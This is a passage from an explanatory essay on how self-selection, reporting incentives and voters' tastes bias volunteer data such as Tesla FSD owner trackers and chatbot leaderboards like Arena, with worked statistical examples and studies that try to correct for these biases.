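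A model's effect is its weighted average outcome minus the weighted average across all models. Suppose models A, B and C complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks, and the site sends half of all sessions to A and a quarter to each of the others. A's extra sessions raise the unweighted average to 62.5%. Weighting A's sessions by 2/3 and the rest by 4/3 corrects for this and lowers the average to 60%. The effects are +10 percentage points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C.

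Arena weights recent sessions more heavily, gives each estimate a 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors, and averages the signals into a headline figure called net improvement. At launch, this figure ranged from +10.7% for GPT-5.5 to −25.1% for Grok 4.3. Because it averages signals as different as praise and command-line errors, +10.7% does not mean that GPT-5.5 finished 10.7% more jobs.

In one sample week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research and lookup at 10.8%. The number of sessions is a better measure of how much evidence there is than the number of tasks, because the site assigns models by session and tasks from the same session are not independent.

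Two of the launch signals partly undid the benefit of random assignment. Bash recovery used only sessions in which the agent had made an error, and steerability used only moments at which the user had corrected it. Random assignment makes two models' sessions comparable as a whole, but not the sessions with errors, because the models make errors in different sessions. An agent that makes errors only on the hardest jobs may recover slowly and score worse than one that makes errors on easy commands and recovers at once.

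Arena corrected much of this in autumn 2026, explaining that under the old scores models got no credit for getting things right the first time. Steerability now covers every turn Arena can judge. The command-line signal, renamed Bash Reliability, counts failures per command. An agent can still lower its failure rate by issuing many trivial commands, much as easy highway miles improve a car's figure on an owner tracker.

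Missing clicks cause a similar problem for confirmed success, since a user who gives up in disgust may not click anything. According to a help page from Arena (2026), the site also sometimes switches models mid-session when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. If such sessions were left out of the count or credited to the replacement model, the least reliable models would look better than they are.

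On November 18, 2026, Arena revised the ranking again, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's changelog. The new Agent Arena Index covers more than 10.9 million sessions, and six narrower indexes cover areas such as coding and tool use. Arena renamed the "confirmed success" signal "Task Completion". It also retired the "tool hallucination" signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist, leaving four equally weighted signals. A signal that every model passes doesn't help rank them, but their all passing it is good news about reliability that a relative index can't show.

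The revision also changed the point of comparison. Under the launch method, adding a strong model lowered every other model's score. If a fourth model with 80% success were added to the invented example above, the average would rise to 65% and A's effect would fall from +10 to +5, although A had not changed. Arena now anchors the scores to a fixed set of established models.

The agent indexes' anchored scores look like scores from pairwise votes, but they come from causal tracing, so the 400-point formula does not apply to them. For example, on November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 more than the runner-up. On the text leaderboard, a lead of that size would mean winning about 65% of decisive votes, but it does not imply that win rate on the Coding Index.

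The underlying signals are closer to a failure rate than pairwise votes are. The share of tasks that users marked as done is an absolute number, and it would fall if every model got worse together. But it depends on what users noticed before they clicked, so code that ran once and broke the next day would count as a success.

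## Who takes part

A drive counts in the tracker's totals only if the driver owns a Tesla, has the software, has received that version, switched it on for that road, joined the tracker and still reports to it. People drop out at each of these steps, and those who remain may have better or worse drives than those who left. Preference arenas have fewer steps, since a voter only has to hear of the site, bring it a question and vote.

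### Six filters on the way to the tracker

| Filter | Probable effect on miles per critical disengagement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the car | Unknown | Tesla owners' roads, weather and habits may be easier or harder for the software than other people's |
| Having the software | Raises it | Owners whose regular routes go badly have less reason to buy it or keep paying |
| Receiving a version early | Usually raises it | Early-access drivers know the software well, although early builds can have more faults |
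| Switching it on for a given road | Raises it | Drivers take over in advance where they expect trouble |
| Joining the tracker | Unknown | Enthusiasts know how to avoid trouble, but some look for hard roads to test, and a scare may prompt an owner to join |
| Continuing after a bad event | Raises it | Drivers with difficult routes leave, while the others go on adding miles |

These directions are inferences about how drivers behave. Tesla could check most of them against its fleet records, but the tracker has data only on drivers who passed all six filters.

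Tesla owners are the target population for claims about how FSD performs for Tesla owners, but they represent drivers in general poorly.

The choice of road probably has the largest effect. Suppose the commuter's 18 miles include 10 on the highway, where the software has one critical disengagement per 1,000 miles, and 8 in the city, where it has one per 100. Over the whole commute, it would average one per 200 miles. Half of the city disengagements happen on one two-mile stretch, so she learns to drive that part herself. Leaving out that ninth of her miles raises her logged average by 60%, to 320 miles per critical disengagement.

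Drivers who quit after a scare can inflate the recorded miles per failure when some drivers face more risk than others. If everyone faced the same risk, quitting would do little harm, because each driver would contribute miles and failures in the right proportion until leaving. Suppose instead that half the drivers live where the software fails once per 100 miles and half where it fails once per 1,000. If they all drove the same distance, they would log one failure per 182 miles. If they all stopped at their first failure, drivers in the difficult places would contribute 100 miles each on average and the others 1,000, so the figure would triple to one failure per 550 miles.

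Several filters on who took part probably contributed to version 14.1's unusually high figure. Tesla first released that version to early-access owners, whereas version 14.2 reached far more people, with a free month's trial for owners who had not bought the software. The tracker lets viewers leave out testers with fewer than 50 miles, which should remove people who tried the software briefly. This changes the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point on any version. Such a small change does not rule out an effect from newcomers, because only 1.1% of drives on 14.2 had a critical disengagement, and half a point would be nearly half of those.

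If the filters mostly push the figure up, a poor result on the tracker is stronger evidence than a good one. This bias would strengthen Martinez's case against the Austin robotaxis and weaken any claim that version 14.1's 9,263 miles proved it safe. The argument fails if most of the drivers who join seek out hard roads, or if they mark needless takeovers as critical.

### Who visits an arena and what they ask

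Arena's audience is much larger. Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 10 million visitors a month, and over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes to date. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some conversations were direct chats with a single model, so the share of battles that end in a vote must be higher.

A small group casts many of the votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the site's public log from May 2023 to August 2024, which contains about 1.8 million blind votes from 491,867 identifiers. The site derived these identifiers from network addresses, so one person may have several. The average identifier cast fewer than four votes, but the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes in the study.

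The public data include little about who takes part. The votes that LMArena released for April to July 2025 don't include voters' age, sex, country or occupation, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) had to group voters by the language of their prompts. Slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, and the next most common languages were Polish, Russian and Chinese. On ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Polish speakers therefore have far more influence on the Arena ranking than their share of AI users would justify, and speakers of Spanish and Arabic probably have less.

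The subjects of the prompts are easier to study. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* classed 25.78% of prompts as coding, 11.65% as creative writing and 6.94% as mathematics. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted the same release of about 136,000 votes into 400 topics and found that software and AI made up about 30%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming. Programmers' use of specialised tools for their daily work may explain some of the gap, but an arena's "overall" ranking still gives coding several times the weight it has among ordinary chatbot users.

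Visitors also test the models instead of using them. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and 205 versions of a question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which chatbots are known for getting wrong. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, although the answers often hardly differed. These prompts make up only about 1% of the release, so by themselves they can't move the ranking much. Testing is harder to detect when the prompts look like ordinary requests. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, warns that visitors may send shorter, simpler prompts than they would in everyday use. It also says that the arena's users lean towards people already interested in AI, and that recruiting through schools and institutions reinforces this.

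Some confidential work is probably missing from LMArena altogether. The site publishes samples of whole conversations, so a lawyer with a client's contract or a nurse with a patient's notes has good reason not to use it. LMArena does rank models by occupation, but it bases these rankings on prompts associated with a profession, regardless of who wrote them. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied a rival arena run by the data company Scale, which knows its contributors' job titles from their résumés. Health professionals wrote 11% of the health questions there, and legal professionals wrote under 4% of the legal ones. If LMArena's users are similar, its medical and legal rankings mostly reflect lay people's opinions of the answers.

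### Do other people prefer different models?

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models at once and then judged them. The researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each group's preferences differed from the average, and weighted the results to match census data.

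Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second and tenth. Chance explains part of this, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should also affect ranks within ethnic and political groups, which differed from the overall ranks by an average of only 1.3 and 1.5 places.

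The topics also differed from Arena's. Health was the most common, at 12.9% of conversations, and technology accounted for 8.1%. Even so, the recruited sample and Arena's voters both favored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came first in the census-weighted ranking and was the strongest of the 23 models that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* compared using Arena votes from the same era.

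Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research, so their employer benefits if people distrust volunteer votes. Their participants are also self-selected, because they signed up to do online studies for money. Weighting by age, ethnicity and politics does not correct for differences in experience with computers.

Gu and colleagues found that, in 32,535 coding battles, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did. Across all subjects, adding the voter's profession to a statistical model of the votes improved its fit, but only slightly, after allowing for the topic of the prompt. The 209 terms added for profession would raise the measure of fit by about 209 through chance alone. It rose by 305, which is more than chance would explain, but the Akaike criterion, a common test of whether extra terms are worth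 their complexity, would have required a rise of more than 418. Profession therefore seems to matter more for particular models and tasks than for the average vote.

The evidence on tone is weaker. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people disliked a human-like tone more in PRISM, a dataset from recruited participants in many countries, than in votes from LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the gap may not be due to who took part.

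None of these studies had arena visitors and a random sample of the public judge the same pairs of answers. Such an experiment would be cheap compared with what developers spend on evaluation, and it would separate the effect of who votes from the effects of differences in topics and models.

### Why size does not cure self-selection

Arena's 82 million votes make it tempting to think that any peculiarities must average out. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed why they don't in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). Let R be 1 for each member of the population who takes part and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the outcome of interest. The error in the participants' average is then

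error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between R and Y across the whole population, f is the fraction of the population recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any dataset without further assumptions. It follows from the definition of covariance. The covariance of R and Y equals f times the error, and it also equals ρ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula.

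In the formula for the error of a sample average, sample size enters only as a fraction of the population. The error also depends on ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and the value being measured. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of N. When people select themselves, ρ need not be that small.

Meng's example was the American presidential election of 2016, with about 230 million eligible voters. Suppose that 1% of them answer polls, that the true split is even, and that ρ is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample has a typical error of σ/√n, and setting the two errors equal gives

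n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

which is about 400. The 2.3 million answers are therefore worth about as much as 400 from a random sample. Worse, an analyst who treated them as random would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point.

An ordinary difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.005. In this example, 1.05% of one candidate's supporters answer, compared with 0.95% of the other's.

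For rare events, even smaller correlations can badly distort the estimated rate. In December 2022 the tracker held about one in every 830 FSD miles. If the software really needed a critical takeover every 200 miles, a correlation of only −0.0012 between a mile being logged and containing a failure would double the tracker's figure to 400. This would mean that miles with a failure were half as likely as other miles to reach the tracker, which is quite possible after six filters.

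The best-known demonstration comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake*, published in *Nature* in 2021, Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues compared three American surveys with official vaccination counts. A survey by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group and Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021 the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's by 14. A panel run by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a week but recruited people much more carefully, and its estimate was far closer to the official count.

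Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's estimate for April was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. Both large surveys had invited people from broad lists and weighted the answers by characteristics such as age and sex. The estimates were still biased because few of those invited replied, and people who were willing to answer a survey were apparently also more willing to get vaccinated. Volunteer trackers and arenas do not invite participants from a broad list at all.

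### When a comparison survives

Defenders of volunteer data have a good reply: many of the claims are comparisons, in which a shared bias cancels out.

UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, shows how much volunteers can differ from the general population. It invited about 9 million people aged 40 to 69, and about 500,000 of them, or 5.5%, joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants...* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that the volunteers smoked less, were less often obese and lived in richer areas. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% lower than the general population's among men and 56% lower among women. Because of this difference, which epidemiologists call the healthy-volunteer effect, an estimate of British death rates at those ages based on the study would be too low by a factor of about two, despite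 its half a million participants.

Comparisons within the study did much better. In *Comparison of Risk Factor Associations in UK Biobank...* (2020), Batty, Gale and colleagues compared UK Biobank with surveys that had far higher response rates. Smoking, for example, about doubled the risk of death from cardiovascular disease in both. Such comparisons can still be biased, though. In *Participation Bias in the UK Biobank Distorts Genetic Associations and Downstream Analyses* (2023), Schoeler, Speed and colleagues found distorted links between genes and traits.

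If the same participants judge systems A and B, we can replace Y in Meng's identity with the difference between the two systems' outcomes. The error in the comparison then depends on the correlation between taking part and that difference. Participants can be much fussier than the public without biasing the comparison, provided they are equally fussy about both systems. If each system has its own participants, the comparison has two separate errors, which cancel only if they are equal.

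Comparisons between versions on a tracker usually fall into this less favourable case. Versions 14.1 and 14.2 had different drivers, so the condition almost certainly failed. The condition is more likely to hold for two minor updates that reached the same owners a few weeks apart. If selection halves the measured failure rate of both versions, the ratio between them is still right, although both rates are too low.

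Even if the drivers stay the same, an improvement can change where they use the software. Suppose an update halves the failure rate on every part of the commuter's route. She now trusts the car with the two-mile stretch that she used to drive herself, so her log goes from one critical disengagement per 320 miles to one per 400. The tracker reports a gain of 25%, although the software has become twice as reliable. The vaccination surveys, by contrast, exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level, because their overestimates grew as more people got vaccinated.

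Arenas come much closer to meeting the condition, since each voter sees both answers and the site draws the models at random. Chen and colleagues found one encouraging sign when they followed votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, partly because individual voters became harsher and partly because newcomers arrived with higher standards. Yet the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change over the same months. This shows that arena voters' comparisons were stable over time, but not that other people would agree with them.

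The condition fails when over-represented people or tasks favour particular models. Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately by topic and correlated each ranking with the overall one, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but 0.70 for web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

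Differences between languages are less certain. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* lists five pairs of models whose order reverses between English and other languages, but these were chosen as the most extreme of 253 pairs, and some of the preferences are based on as few as five votes.

A change in the mix of tasks can easily reverse a narrow lead. Suppose model A wins 60% of coding battles against model B and 47% of the rest. If coding makes up 30% of prompts, A wins 50.9% overall and leads by six rating points, about the gap between first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. If coding makes up 4%, as it does on ChatGPT, A wins 47.5% and trails by 17 points.

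Reducing the share of coding prompts cannot reverse a wide lead. If model A leads model B by 110 points, it wins about 65% of their battles. If 30% of prompts are about coding, A must win half of the other battles to reach that total, even if it wins every coding battle. Reducing coding's share therefore could not put B ahead by more than a trivial margin. This bound works because the arena has votes on both kinds of task. It does not cover differences between people who visit arenas and people who never do, because the second group has cast no votes.

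## What participants record: reporting incentives, fan loyalty and voters' tastes

Owners of identical cars can log different failure rates on the same road because each decides when to take over, whether safety required it and whether to record it. Some also have reasons to prefer a good or a bad result. Arena's visitors cannot see which brand they are judging, so they cannot favor one, but their votes also depend on their tastes, attention and expectations.

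### The judgement behind "critical"

The definitions on the FSD Community Tracker allow two drivers to record the same car behaviour differently. They include braking for "late deceleration" and count any "unsafe action" as critical, but they set no distance or speed as the limit. Suppose a car approaching a red light at 40 miles an hour would start to brake by itself 70 metres before the light. A cautious driver brakes at 100 metres, logs a critical disengagement and never finds out that the car would have stopped. A trusting driver, who would have stepped in at 50 metres, has nothing to log.

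Tesla drivers describe the same uncertainty. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) analyses interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier release of the software. One driver took over before a turn, and a passenger said afterwards that the car "would have turned, but it looked scary". Nordhoff concludes that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. The interviews contain 138 mentions of drivers taking over because they expected a failure, but only three of the car running a red light or stop sign. Nordhoff got these counts by searching the transcripts for key words that appeared close together, so they show what drivers talked about, not how often they took over.

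Other people in and around the car also influence the decision to take over. Drivers told Nordhoff that they took over to calm passengers, to avoid angering someone behind them or because they were embarrassed. One said most of their takeovers were out of concern for how other drivers would feel. The tracker classes takeovers made out of courtesy as non-critical, but a driver who brakes with a frightened passenger in the car may well remember the moment as dangerous.

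*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), an earlier paper on the same interviews, cites research on automation going back to the 1990s that suggests people switch a machine off when they trust their own skill more than the machine. Test data from Google and Mercedes-Benz, reported in *Autonomous Vehicles*, are consistent with this. The monthly rate at which test drivers took over had a correlation of 0.73 with the rate at which the system switched itself off, possibly because each failure made drivers warier. But harder roads would raise both rates even if the drivers' trust never changed.

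Differences in drivers' caution can easily outweigh differences between cars. Suppose a car gets into 40 alarming situations in 10,000 miles, and would resolve 36 by itself and fail in the other 4. A driver who takes over in all 40 logs one critical disengagement per 250 miles. A driver who waits longer and takes over in only 8, including the 4 real failures, logs one per 1,250 miles. The true rate is one failure per 2,500 miles, so both logs make the car look worse than it is.

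Drivers' growing trust can make an improvement look larger than it is. If an update halves the number of alarming situations, the car gets into 20 of them, of which it would resolve 18 and fail in 2. Suppose the cautious driver now trusts the car enough to let it handle half of the 18. The driver still takes over in the other 9 and in the 2 failures, which makes 11 takeovers, or one per 909 miles. The logged miles per takeover have risen 3.6-fold, although the car has become only twice as reliable.

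Too much trust can also hide failures. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, found that drivers grew complacent with Autopilot, and some let their minds wander or even slept. FSD Beta still needed constant supervision at the time, but drivers may relax as the software improves. A driver who is looking away when the car rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction will log the drive as free of failures.

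Comparing each driver's results across software versions removes lasting differences in caution between drivers. Roth could do this for only 17 testers between versions 13 and 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. If they started near the version 13.2 average, where 3.5% of drives had a critical disengagement, the share of drives with one fell by nearly half. The tracker's headline figure improved more than fourfold, from 444 miles to about 1,950. New drivers or growing trust could explain part of the gap between these two results, but Roth's comparison is also biased against finding improvement. It includes only testers with at least one critical disengagement on each version, so it leaves out anyone who went from several to none.

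Changes to the car's screen may also affect the log. Roth attributes the rise in disengagements of all kinds on build 14.3.2 to a rewrite of part of Tesla's software. The same build began asking drivers why they had taken over, which could have reminded them to log minor events. The share of clean drives recovered on the next build, 14.3.3. If Tesla kept the prompt, the recovery makes Roth's explanation more likely.

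### What drivers stand to gain

The tracker recognises its top contributors each week, which could help or harm the data depending on what earns the recognition. A prize for miles encourages people to log uneventful drives, which the calculation needs, but also rewards long motorway trips. A prize for reported problems would encourage drivers to look for them. There is no direct evidence of either effect on the tracker, but Tesla owners have changed their driving before to earn a much bigger prize than a weekly mention. In 2021 Tesla began to grant access to its FSD Beta software according to a "Safety Score". Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* reports that within 48 hours owners were tweeting about how they gamed the score, for example by not braking for cyclists or by driving around the block over and over.

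Some drivers also have money at stake. Vice found that the early testers, whom Tesla chose, tended to be investors, presidents of owners' clubs or other public enthusiasts. Most posted referral links that earned them benefits such as free charging. It is unknown how many of the tracker's contributors own Tesla shares. Musk publicly praised the tracker in January 2025, when Tesla was valued at $1.3 trillion. Hetzner names self-driving as one of the main reasons for that valuation, so the praise gave shareholders more reason to care about the tracker's results. Yet Electrek reports that fans and shareholders often dismiss the tracker, so some of the people with the strongest motive to improve its figures may not contribute to it.

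Early testers also risked losing access to the software. Tesla's agreement with them asked them to share their experiences "responsibly and selectively" and said that many people wanted the company to fail. One tester, the YouTuber Galileo Russell, deleted a video in which his car swerved towards pedestrians. Electrek reported that, according to an investor who had circulated the clip, Russell said he feared losing access and that Tesla fans were angry with him. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Tester Complains, Gets Told Off By Elon Musk* reports that in 2022 Musk publicly rebuked another tester for criticizing a version the tester had asked to try. These cases are good evidence of pressure on people who post videos under their own names. A database entry attracts less attention, and Tesla now sells the software widely, so most owners have little reason to fear losing access. The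 pressure probably matters most for versions that go to early-access drivers first, as version 14.1 did.

Fans who want defects fixed have a reason to report failures, which works against a flattering record. Fortune (2021) described fans who were happy to be unpaid testers, and some called themselves guinea pigs. One of Nordhoff's interviewees took over whenever the car headed into a bicycle lane and reported it. Another tried every update on the same stretches of road and stopped using an update if it did something very bad a few times. Such a driver reports failures from a hard route and then adds no easy miles to balance them.

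Hostility to Tesla could lower the figure further. Owners who paid up to $15,000 for software that Tesla promised would one day drive without supervision have a grievance, and Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, writes openly as one of them. Martinez, the tracker's host, told Hetzner that "Elon is gambling". Neither man's opinion is evidence that anyone has entered false reports. The most hostile people probably aren't customers and so can't contribute. Forrester, a research company, found that Tesla's customers still loved the brand in 2025, while non-customers were less inclined to trust it.

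### Loyalty can bias the figure either way

A loyal driver may give the car more time before taking over and may record a frightening moment as non-critical. Both habits raise miles per critical disengagement. But the driver may also take the car to the hardest junction in town and log every fault to help Tesla improve it. Suppose a fan records one in three critical events as non-critical, which raises the figure by half, but also chooses roads where failures are twice as common, which halves it. If a neutral driver would record 400 miles per critical disengagement, the fan would record 300.

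Russell's case shows how hard it is to predict one person's behavior from loyalty. According to Fortune (2022), a few months after he deleted the video, the self-described "world's biggest Tesla fanboy" told his viewers that he no longer used FSD for ordinary driving because the number of disengagements frustrated him.

Research on car owners suggests that loyal customers forgive faults more than they deny them. In an early study of Tesla, the market-research firm JD Power found that owners saw themselves as pioneers and stayed enthusiastic about cars with many problems. Branding Strategy Insider's *How Tesla’s Brand Image Shields Its Low Quality Issues*, a marketing blog post, discusses the same contradiction between Tesla's quality and satisfaction scores for 2020. If drivers behave the same way on the tracker, loyalty should affect whether they call a takeover critical more than whether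 they log it. Loyalty would then bias the count of all disengagements less than it biases the headline figure.

Owners also distinguish between the functions of driver-assistance systems. In the survey behind *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, experienced users of several functions agreed most strongly that their cars detected the vehicle ahead, and less strongly that the cars braked and accelerated smoothly. Fans who praised everything equally would not produce that pattern, but the survey did not compare the ratings with how the cars performed. Celmer, in a thesis at Arizona State University, suggests that trust in a brand may also affect whether people rely on its automation too much or too little. If so, loyalty would influence when drivers take over, and therefore what there is to log.

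Owners can also be loyal to Tesla without being loyal to Musk. Fortune (2023) reported that most Model 3 owners in a Bloomberg survey thought his public statements harmed the company's mission. *Disapproval Of Elon Musk Top Reason Why Tesla Model 3 Owners Jump Ship* (Dnistran, 2023) reported from the same survey that his conduct was the most common reason for switching to another brand, at 21.5%.

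A constant bias would barely affect comparisons over time, but loyalty to Tesla has changed. The share of its owners who chose another Tesla fell from 60.9% in 2024 to 54.2% in the first half of 2025, according to The Autopian. Those months overlap with the apparent decline in FSD that Electrek found in the tracker's figures. Disenchanted owners may have judged FSD more harshly in their logs, or they may have sold their cars, leaving more forgiving drivers to do the reporting. The totals are not enough to determine which effect was larger, or whether either mattered.

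### What voters reward when the names are hidden

LMArena hides the models' names, but voters can still tell how long an answer is, whether it has headings and bold type, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with them. Developers can tune their models to voters' preferences for these features.

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer wrongly claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge AI concludes that voters skim for two seconds and choose the answer that is longer, better formatted and more confident.

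Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it gains if developers stop trusting free votes. It does not describe how it chose the 500 votes or who judged them. The meaning of the 52% is also unclear, because two people choosing at random between "left" and "right" would disagree half the time, or three-quarters of the time if they used all four of Arena's buttons. Surge AI also presents its disagreements with voters as the voters' mistakes, which is fair for the cake pan example but not for questions without a right answer.

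Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careful people agree on such questions. They recruited four computer science students with a strong interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged four models' answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", rating the thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately.

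The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Even for comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-4o, it never exceeded about 0.20. Four students are a small sample, but the result weakens Surge AI's argument. Conscientious judges can disagree about many of these votes, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a voter was careless, and a site can't find careless voters just by looking for people who disagree with the others.

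Zhao and colleagues call such votes arbitrary but think they have some value. If people split evenly between two essays on education, that is evidence that neither model is better at that task. The votes become a problem when questions like this displace the ones on which models differ.

Careless voting distorts rankings less than a shared taste does. If half of all voters chose at random, a model that would win 64% of careful votes would get 57%, and its 100-point lead would shrink to about 50. It would still be ahead, and more votes would make that clearer. But if most voters prefer long answers, long-winded models gain an advantage, and more votes only make that advantage more certain.

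Zhao and colleagues also simulated careless voting by replacing some of about 55,000 public Arena votes with random ones. When they replaced 10%, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. These five-place moves are less dramatic than they look, because many models in the lower half of the table had similar scores. The three models together also appeared in under 10% of the votes, so a typical margin of error for each was already about 16 points. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

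### Voters who become harder to please

A voter's standards can also change. In their November 2026 study, Chen and colleagues asked whether people judge the same AI models more harshly over time. They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, covering 106 models in 2,231 pairs. Both models in each vote were fixed versions, either dated releases that the developer had promised not to change or models with published weights.

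The study treats a voter as having a threshold of acceptable quality. If neither answer reaches it, the voter presses "both are bad". To measure changes over time, the researchers estimated

both bad = α(pair) + β × months + error

where α(pair) is a separate baseline for each pair of models and β is the monthly change in the share of such votes. Because every pair has its own baseline, the arrival of better or worse models can't produce the trend.

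The share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 2.1), from an average of 17.1%. A simpler comparison gives a similar result. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024. Overall it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an average of 5.3 months between the early and late votes.

Apart from the voters, the questions, the way developers ran the models or the design of the website might have changed. The researchers therefore repeated the estimate under conditions that limit each explanation:

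| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 |
| Same, adjusted for language, subject and difficulty of the prompt | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single answer | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
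| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The trend holds in every check, and the last three rows show that it comes from the voters, both regulars and newcomers. Seeing one strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, so voters' standards seem to rise gradually with experience. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters demanded more or just noticed more flaws.

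Harder questions remain the most plausible rival explanation. The public log contains no text, only labels such as "complexity" and "problem solving", and questions with the same label may have become more demanding as people learned what AI could do. The size of the trend is also less certain than its direction. In the log, 92% of the votes date from 2024, and half come from pairs with a record of about two months or less. The researchers put the yearly rise at about 21 points, but among pairs with at least six months of votes the rate was only 1.10 points a month, or 13 a year. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising at that pace.

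Rising standards among voters can completely hide progress in the models. The average model in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. Someone who tracked only that percentage would have concluded that chatbots had not improved. A developer who left a model unchanged would have seen its rejections climb and might have looked for a fault that did not exist.

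The ranking held up much better, but not completely. The stronger model's share of decisive votes was level in 2024 but had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes. Rejections also affect the scores, because Arena's formula treats them as ties. The extra rejections in the study replaced decisive votes, so they pull the models' scores together. For example, if a model wins two-thirds of decisive votes and ordinary ties stay at 19%, a rise in "both are bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% shrinks its lead from about 77 points to 68. The order does not change, and the model still wins the same share of decisive votes.

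Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. They tested the idea on 18 models with many votes. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. That average fell to 0.19 points after the researchers subtracted, for each model, the monthly changes in pairs that did not include it. The subtraction removes a change in standards that affects all models equally, but it would also hide a real decline in all of them at once.

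Owner trackers could try something similar. Hetzner reported that in early 2025 Tesla's latest software ran only on newer cars, so owners with the older computer had to wait for it. If drivers who stay on one old version log more critical disengagements per mile each month, their standards have probably risen or their roads have become harder. If they log fewer, they may have learned to avoid the software's weak spots.

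### Correcting for style

Arena's first remedy for voters' tastes, style control, adds the visible differences between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s·x)/400))

Here *x* is the difference in style, such as how much longer A's answer is, and *s* is the number of rating points this difference is worth. The calculation estimates *s* and the models' scores together from the votes. It can separate the two because each model's answers vary in length. If A does better against B when A's answer is unusually long, the calculation attributes the improvement to length.

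Suppose A leads B by 50 points and usually writes answers twice as long. If doubling the length adds 40 points, correcting for length reduces A's lead to 10.

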